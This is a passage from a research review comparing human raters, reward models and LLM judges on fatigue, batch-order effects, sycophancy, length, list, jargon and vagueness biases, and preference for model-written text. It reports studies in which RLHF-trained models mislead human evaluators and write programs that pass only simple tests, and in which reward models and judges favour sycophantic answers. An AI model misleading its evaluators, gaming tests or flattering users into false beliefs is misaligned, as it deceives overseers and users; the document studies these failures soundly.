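The evidence on mood is even weaker. In *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) asked 600 online workers how they felt before giving them short tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or reading distorted letters. Those in a pleasant mood produced work of over 20% higher quality. But Qiu and colleagues did not assign the moods, so something else, such as health or money worries, could have affected both mood and work. Fewer than a quarter of the workers reported an unpleasant mood, or about 11 in each of the 12 experimental conditions.

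*Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* gives a reason to distrust self-reported mood. Workers did better creative work when experimenters had made them feel happy, but workers who merely said they were happy did worse. Creative work is not rating, so this does not settle the matter for raters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to mood and fatigue, but tests the idea on simulated annotators whose moods and tiredness follow rules the researchers chose. None of this work tests whether a bad mood makes a rater easier to persuade.

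The evidence on pay comes from a better experiment. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) randomly divided 307 people labelling images into six groups. They were given clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard, and were paid either £4.50 alone or £4.50 plus up to £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with the vague standard. Because everyone received the same base pay, the experiment doesn't measure the harm done by low pay. In the 2024 experiment on performance pressure, by contrast, people who stood to lose payment took longer over their decisions and were less accurate.

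Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators $3 for each correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for each wrong one, and up to $9 for a confident, correct verdict on a program. The bonus for being right did not keep the evaluators from being misled.

### What stands in for fatigue in a machine

Developers often put many items in a single prompt to save money. A language model does not get tired as it works through them, but its judgment of one item can depend on the items before it.

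In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had nine open-weight models judge 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. For the five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the shuffle changed 11% to 22% of decisions on whether comments were harmful or short answers were correct. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed far fewer. The four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Measured against human labels, the models were overall about as good at telling good items from bad in batches as when they judged each item alone. An average score would therefore have hidden changes to individual decisions, such as a student's correct answer being marked "partial" in a different batch.

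The error is partly systematic. A majority vote over nine orderings of the same batch reversed fewer than half of the changed decisions. Even a majority vote over fifteen different batches disagreed with the single-item verdict in 8% to 18% of cases. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

One source of this dependence is the model's own previous verdicts. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to half of that gap could arise without any bias, because each proposal appeared once per batch and the ones left after a good proposal are slightly worse on average. But when Li and Ding controlled for each proposal's quality,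 an acceptance still lowered the chance of another for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect reached back three verdicts. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people also avoid streaks when making decisions in sequence.

An effect like fatigue would grow with the length of the session. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested for this by showing 12 models a run of earlier verdicts, either 90% "yes" or 90% "no", before each new item. The earlier verdicts shifted answers by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was the same after 50 turns as after 5. It was about twice as large on items where a model was already unsure. Temkit says the answers moved towards the earlier verdicts, but the paper's formula counts such movement as positive and the reported average is negative, so the direction is in doubt. Either way, the shift did not grow with the number of turns, which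 is unlike anything in the research on tired raters.

Judging several criteria at once degrades smaller models' judgments more. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made a 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, while a stronger judge changed less.

Order affects human raters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Human raters can't be made to forget what they have just read, but a developer can give an LLM judge each item in a fresh prompt, which removes the influence of neighbouring items. Xie and Alanwar note that storing the shared instructions recovers most of the extra cost.

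An LLM judge's marks can shift when the model changes, even if each grading call starts with a fresh prompt. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 essays. On a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although their scores correlated about equally well with people's. Replacing one version of a model with the next moved its marks by up to 133 points. Repeating a grading call made the score steadier but no closer to the human mark. Unlike a human rater's bad day, which affects only that day's work, a new model version shifts every mark until someone recalibrates it.

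### More time, better tools and more training

Since much of the human weakness comes from working conditions, better conditions should reduce it. The correct answers in QuALITY are evidence for this, because they came from several people working without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not show the misleading arguments to raters who had plenty of time, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 24-point rise would disappear if raters had longer.

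Scheduling and instructions are simple places to start. The TOEFL raters did best with two-hour sessions, and *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reported signs of fatigue after only an hour. That study's labelling tool made the work feel less demanding, but this doesn't show that it made the labels more accurate. Laux and colleagues' best group, which had both clear rules and the bonus, reached about 87% accuracy but took 32% longer per image than the fastest group. Rules work best when someone can state in advance what a right answer looks like. Even with a rule for recognising invented quotations, a rater still has to look each quotation up.

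Training and selection help as well. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) found that training was critical for reliable emotion labels, and its short screening tests predicted with up to 80% accuracy who would label well. But the false approval rates in Wen and colleagues' experiment come from evaluators who had already been trained and screened. The researchers gave every evaluator ten practice items and dropped 10 of the 45 freelancers and 10 of the 20 programmers, including people who agreed blindly with the model's arguments.

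The programmers also had a good tool, since they could run any test they liked. But they wrote simple tests, and the model had been rewarded in training for programs that passed simple tests, so their tests failed to catch wrong programs. The full set of APPS tests would have exposed every wrong program, but anyone who had those tests wouldn't have needed a human to judge the programs.

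## Agreement, length, lists, jargon and vagueness: raters and reward models on the same pairs

An older experiment at Anthropic compared people and reward models on the same items, which Wen and colleagues did not do. It used answers that agree with a user's mistake. A later study added length, lists, jargon and vagueness, and found that reward models choose much as people do on some of these features and very differently on others.

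### Agreeing with a user's mistake

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that all rocks are solid or that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In each prompt, a user stated one of them and asked for a comment. One answer agreed convincingly with the user, and another corrected the mistake.

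Some corrections were a single line, such as "I don't think that's right," while others explained in a paragraph why the user was wrong. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the one-line correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

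The 95% figure is weak evidence about sycophancy. The sycophantic answer was a full paragraph of argument and the correction was one line, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail more than agreement. There is also no equivalent figure for humans, because people compared the sycophantic answers only with the explained corrections.

Five crowd-workers judged each of those pairs, making 1,330 comparisons in all, and were told not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model showed the same pattern. The crowd-workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, which probably made it easier for them to accept a correction.

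The design also put the reward model at a disadvantage. For each misconception, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write 4,096 sycophantic answers, then kept the one that a related Anthropic reward model scored highest. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4,096 lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. Some of that lead would come from persuasiveness that also works on people. The rest would come from quirks of the reward model used for selection, and the Claude 2 reward model was more likely than the crowd-workers to share those quirks. The paper describes no such selection for the explained corrections.

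The ranking by difficulty may add to this disadvantage. Sharma and colleagues called a misconception hard if Claude 2, which is closely related to the reward model, gave it a high probability of being true. Crowd-workers might have found different misconceptions hard. This experiment can't show which evaluator is easier to persuade.

A reward model can let through a lot of sycophancy when it chooses among many answers. Sharma and colleagues told a language model to write deceptive answers, sampled 4,096 for each misconception, and had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, its pick was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which picks a truthful answer whenever one exists, would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So a truthful answer was available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model chose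 a sycophantic one instead in about two-thirds of those cases.

Even so, the answers the reward model selected were more truthful on average than the deceptive model's ordinary output. The reward model did better still when the researchers began the conversation with a request for factual accuracy, so it could detect some of the falsehoods it otherwise rewarded.

### Two versions of the same answer

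*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It used 100 questions for each. The length, list and jargon questions came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific.

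GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Evaluators saw only the two rewrites and compared them. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as by making the prose smoother, and comparing two rewrites makes those changes similar in both versions.

Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. For every feature except vagueness, the voters were online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. They judged at most three pairs per feature, earned about $15 an hour and had to justify each choice in writing, so fatigue and haste should have had little effect. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers voted on those pairs. They knew what the study was testing, which makes the human verdicts on vagueness less trustworthy.

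The same pairs went to four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, and to three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which an evaluator picks the version with the added feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which a model's pick differs from the human majority's. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model picks the version with the feature in pair i, and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for people. Over N pairs,

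skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ  and  miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

An evaluator can match people's skew exactly and still disagree with them half the time, as in this invented example with padded answers:

| Pair | People's choice | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padded | Padded |
| 2 | Padded | Plain |
| 3 | Plain | Padded |
| 4 | Plain | Plain |

Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on pairs 2 and 3, so the miscalibration rate is also 50%.

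These pairs have no answer key, and the human majority may be wrong, so neither rate is a false approval rate. A high skew is also not a fault if the feature improves the answer, as a list may do for a question about recipe steps.

### Where people and models differ

The reward model results in the table are averages over all four models. The upper limit for length is calculated from the overall miscalibration rate of 39.4%.

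| Added feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

On lists, reward models and people nearly always made the same choice. If that taste is a mistake, it is a shared error.

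The reward models chose the padded answer more than half the time, while people rejected it about two-thirds of the time. The people's choice is easier to defend, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

The reward models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, so they showed little preference either way, while people disliked it. Jargon makes an answer to an everyday question harder to use, so a judge of helpfulness should mark it down. The reward models agreed with people no more often than chance would predict. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while an evaluator that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree on about 49%.

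Vagueness is the most worrying feature because it clearly makes a technical answer worse. In one example, which asked how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, the human majority preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward models gave a higher score to one that listed broad headings with little under each. The only human votes on vagueness came from the researchers themselves, though they agreed with one another more than the voters on any other feature did.

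On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to people's, yet the models and people disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Much of that disagreement may be noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among voters as 100% for a unanimous verdict and 67% for a two-to-one verdict. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. The sycophancy pairs averaged 74.1% and the length pairs 71.9%. If the human verdict on a pair is close to a coin toss, even an excellent evaluator will often disagree with it. The study had only one panel of voters, so it can't show how often a second panel would have disagreed with the first.

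The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Noise can't explain the judges' results, because they all leaned the same way. This is the study's clearest case of a cue that sways the models but not, on average, people. However, the cue concerns tone more than truth. GPT-4o's instructions were to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language without overdoing it, and the questions invited opinions. The result doesn't show how often these judges would endorse a false statement.

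The LLM judges also differed greatly from people on length, but such results depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on padded answers. Three, including a Llama model, preferred the padded version; GPT-4o was nearly neutral; and a Claude model preferred the shorter one. All five nearly always chose a complete answer over a shorter one that was cut off.

LLM judges may also understand verbosity differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, LLM judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The human raters may have considered whether the words were needed, but inconsistent ratings would also lower their correlation.

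### How a mild preference becomes a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data to find the source of the reward models' preferences. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Training can turn these mild preferences into much stronger ones.

Suppose that lists have nothing to do with anything else annotators value. To reproduce a 65.5% win rate in the Bradley–Terry model, training must give lists a score lead of

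ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points

and the same calculation gives jargon a lead of about 0.18 points. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, some worth far more than that, so the lead seldom decides which scores higher. In two versions of the same answer, almost everything else is equal. The list then wins nearly every time, and so would a feature with a lead of only 0.18. Annotators who choose lists about two times in three still choose plain prose the third time. A reward model that ranks the same two answers by score does not.

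Training a policy on these scores can push the preference further. From the general solution that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward Bias Substitution*, it follows that a feature with a lead of s points has its odds multiplied by

e^(s/w)

where w is the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If w is 1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of 1.9, which matches the annotators' own preference. If w is 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 600. A policy that began by using lists in half its answers would end up using them in nearly all of them.

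This accounts for the reward models' strong preference for lists, but people shared that preference on the rewritten pairs, so it produced little disagreement. Jargon is a better example of a reward model learning the wrong preference. Annotators slightly favoured answers with jargon in the training data, but people strongly disliked it when the content stayed the same. This may be because technical terms tend to appear in more knowledgeable answers. The training choices don't show whether annotators liked the jargon or the knowledge that came with it, so a reward model can learn to reward the wrong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

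Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because the reward model favored features that people slightly disliked. Both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, and the gap could be smaller on natural answers, which also differ in other ways.

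### How far human choices favour agreement

The same mechanism could produce sycophancy if annotators tend to choose agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowd-workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model used these features to predict the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

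That analysis did not separate sycophancy from warranted agreement, such as agreeing with a user who says something true. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an LLM grader assess both the user's claim and how strongly each answer supported it. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers then compared the answers people chose with those they rejected in three datasets.

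| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | More agreeable answer's share, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives figures for agreement that can be compared with those for lists (65.5%) and jargon (54.4%) in the Skywork data. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement is weaker than the one for lists and somewhat stronger than the one for jargon. It almost disappears in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

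Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, people favoured agreement by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. People in Community Alignment also penalised agreement with users' unsupported beliefs about themselves, by 7.7 points.

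Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it. That is fair as a description of the annotators, but a reward model can still learn the wrong pattern from their choices. If most users' claims are valid, annotators will usually be right to choose agreement, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is valid. The same problem arises with jargon. The study did not train reward models on the three datasets, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

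Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on prompts that contained a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so a reward model's effect on sycophancy depends heavily on which questions people ask.

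Their analysis also shows that counting how often annotators prefer agreement isn't enough to predict the reward model's leaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, what counts is the average of the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the agreeing answer wins a comparison. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and 1% of the time in a tenth. The average is

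0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

which is below zero, so the reward model would favour correction on average. A few errors that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. Chatbot Arena works this way, and it had by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers were asked to judge as if they had written the request, yet the dataset's gap on those claims was small and its overall gap was the largest of the three. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture. A proper test would randomly assign the same answers to be judged by either the users who asked the questions or outsiders.

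In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, LLM judges favoured agreeable answers far more than people did. This is a reason to doubt that replacing human raters with AI feedback would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for the replacement, which might help if human preferences are the source of sycophancy.

A judge's instructions can also lead it to reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write rubrics for 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small Llama model trained on such rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small given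 how the researchers chose the values, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

### Repairs and what they leave behind

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with more training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models to choose the originally preferred answer over the altered one. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs.

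Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between reward models and people halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
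| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Results for sycophancy and lists may have got slightly worse, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so training them to penalize these features moved their preferences away from people's.

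The repair also shows that skew alone is a poor measure of success, because reward models can choose jargon about as rarely as people do but in different cases. When the researchers trained the models on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%, but their choices still differed from people's on at least a third of the jargon pairs.

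Developers have since changed how they train reward models, and the models no longer consistently favor longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including newer ones from the Skywork family. They paired a wrong answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems with a right answer that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. Padding made an older model much more likely to prefer the right answer, but it made several newer ones less likely to, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length, and apparently overcorrected.

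Sycophancy has proved more persistent. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, but no human raters. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right without help, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Almost all of this switching was due to the suggestion, except in the older model, which had the highest rate. That model endorsed the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, although it had chosen that answer unaided, so some of its switching was probably instability.

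Confident wording misled all five reward models as well. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a right answer began with an admission of uncertainty. They also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model produced its score. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and the position of the answer. For sycophancy, the method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without making something else worse, such as reducing agreement with right ones. One would expect this if reward models learn about agreement from data in which it is often justified.

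Removing one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. With the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both, probably because hedging takes extra words.

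Shorter answers may also be more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the penalty in their training experiment had no clear effect on it.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from such a set can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved, because the difference may appear only in the answers a policy learns to write. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. The same doubt applies to Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair, because they tested the repaired reward models on fixed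 pairs and RewardBench but did not train a policy against the repaired models to see which features its answers would pick up instead.

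## Descriptions written by people and by language models

Experimenters can add length, lists or jargon to an answer one at a time, but a language model's ordinary prose combines many such features, and readers may respond to the style as a whole. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much this style appeals to people and to models. Models chose products with model-written descriptions far more often than people did. The gap was smaller for scientific papers and films, and later studies have not always found a gap.

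### Two descriptions of one item

The experiment used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a description written by people, which was the seller's text for a product, the abstract for a paper and a Wikipedia plot summary for a film. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one model each from the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families wrote rival descriptions. The same five models then read every pair of human and model-written descriptions in both orders and recommended a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy.

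Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice without knowing who or what had written each description. They saw only descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Item and model that described it | People choosing the model's version | Models choosing it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
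| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The models' real preferences may be stronger than these figures suggest, because some models often pick whichever item comes first. Suppose a model does so 80% of the time and otherwise chooses the model-written text nine times in ten. Over both orders, its share is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

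so a strong preference looks like a mild one. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time.

### Why the argument needs the human choices

It could be reasonable to prefer one description in a pair even though both concern the same item. A clear description may suggest a careful seller, and a good abstract makes a paper easier to use. Without a comparison with human raters, the 89% might only show that GPT-4 writes better product descriptions than sellers do.

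If GPT-4's descriptions were better, people should have preferred them too. Laurito and colleagues therefore treat the share of human choices that favored those descriptions as an upper limit on what real quality can explain, and they count only the language models' excess over that share as bias.

This reasoning assumes that people notice every sign of quality that models detect. The research assistants were not buying anything, and someone unfamiliar with a field could easily miss that one abstract reports the findings more fully than another. The models wrote their abstracts from the full paper, so some may have been more informative than the authors' own. For films, the models were given only the title and year and wrote from memory, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

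The product test is better controlled because GPT-4 first extracted a list of features from the seller's text, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. Their descriptions could hardly contain more true information than the seller's. They are unlikely to have had enough hidden merit to explain a 53-point gap, especially as people tended to prefer the sellers' versions.

The human figures have another weakness, because people could say they had no preference, while the models' figures leave out failed choices. If the human percentages include undecided answers in the total, they understate how often people chose the model's version when they had a preference. For descriptions by GPT-4, the gap between people and models would disappear if 17% of answers about films or 22% of those about papers were undecided. For products, 60% would have to be undecided. There were also only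 six people per type of item, so one person whose share differed from the others' by 30 points would move the average by five points. Only the product gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain it.

Even that result shows a difference in taste more clearly than a difference in persuadability. An evaluator who cared only about the product would choose each version half the time. The models chose the product described by GPT-3.5 16 percentage points more often than that, while people chose it 21 points less often. Unless undecided answers account for the human figure, the sellers' descriptions swayed people at least as much as GPT-3.5's swayed the models.

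### The exchange over the result

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were not told who had written each text, so they may have responded to regularities of style rather than to the writer's identity. Yu also suggested that the human texts might have been less polished, and that models trained to communicate effectively might simply prefer effective writing.

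Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that style may be the cause, but argue that treating an "AI style" as evidence that a product is better is still a mistake. In response to the point about polish, they say that sellers often hire professional writers and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They add that they included human judges to test whether the models' texts were more effective, since prose that works better on models than on people is effective only for an audience of models.

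The reply is convincing about product descriptions but weaker about paper abstracts. People chose GPT-4's abstract over the human-written one 61% of the time, so the models' preference may have been partly justified. Both sides want larger and more varied groups of human judges.

### A shared taste or a preference for one's own writing

Models might favour this style because they recognise their own work, a tendency known as self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by re-analysing 21,828 choices from the original experiment. It controlled for how much the judges as a whole liked each model's writing and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, then measured whether judges still favoured their own writing.

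The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage but could have missed a three-point advantage. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

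*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) also points to a shared preference among language models. It reports that LLM judges prefer generated summaries to human ones even when the generator has only a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to summarise better than a person, so the judges were probably responding to style.

Familiarity may explain why language models would favour descriptions written by other models. Żatuchin cites research in which judges gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar data may produce text that is predictable to one another. Judges favour their own text in some settings, but not consistently. In another study that Żatuchin cites, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, while nine favoured the other answers.

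### Later comparisons with human readers

A study of job applications found a result close to the original one. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common and had models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models preferred their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chooses its own version about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

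Human annotators compared some of the same summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 chose their own summaries even in cases where the annotators thought the human-written one was better. This supports the original finding with somewhat newer models, although only three annotators judged each pairing of sources. When the alternative came from another model, the preference was weaker and sometimes reversed. GPT-4o, for example, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. This again looks more like a preference the models share than self-preference.

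*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) covers the most recent models in this section. It compares 100 human short stories from Reddit with 100 by models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as originality and fluency. They rated the models' stories significantly higher than the human ones on two qualities, while an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11.

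Those counts exaggerate the difference, because the judge's scores varied so little that even small gaps were statistically significant. On overall creativity, the judge scored the models' stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones, and people scored them 0.11 points higher. Averaged over all 11 qualities, though, the judge favoured the models' stories more than people did, by 0.40 points compared with 0.14. Some people read the stories in Italian, and Gemini had translated the human ones, which may have hidden part of the difference in style from these readers. The judge was also a much older model than the ones that wrote the stories.

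*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reported the opposite result for passages by a skilled writer. The study used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each, and 556 people and 13 models chose the version that better fitted the style. Without authorship labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4% of the time. The strength of the human writing may have removed the models' usual preference, which would be consistent with Yu's letter. The task may also have mattered, because participants chose the closer match to a named style, not the text they found more appealing.

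In other settings, people also prefer machine prose. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from online platforms. They judged the AI answer less human in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, mainly because the revised texts were clearer and more exciting. So the 36% for product descriptions does not show how people respond to machine prose in general.

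### Favouritism and leniency in peer review

In peer review, other effects can easily look like this bias. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review using DeepSeek models to write and review research papers. The model-written papers won 66% of comparisons with human papers on the same topic and lost 26%. Human annotators did not share this preference. The win rate is more troubling because the writing system had predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments, though a reviewer could not easily have known this from the paper alone.

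Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences. At ICLR, reviews written with an LLM's help seemed to favour papers written the same way by an extra 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. But when the researchers compared different reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant.

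They concluded that LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, and that LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews generated entirely by GPT-4o, for example, gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that scores this way will seem most generous to whichever group people score lowest, even if it doesn't favour that group's style. The conference data therefore give little evidence of a special preference for machine-written papers, though most of the verdicts came from people using an LLM, not from a model alone.

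### What this means for choosing a judge

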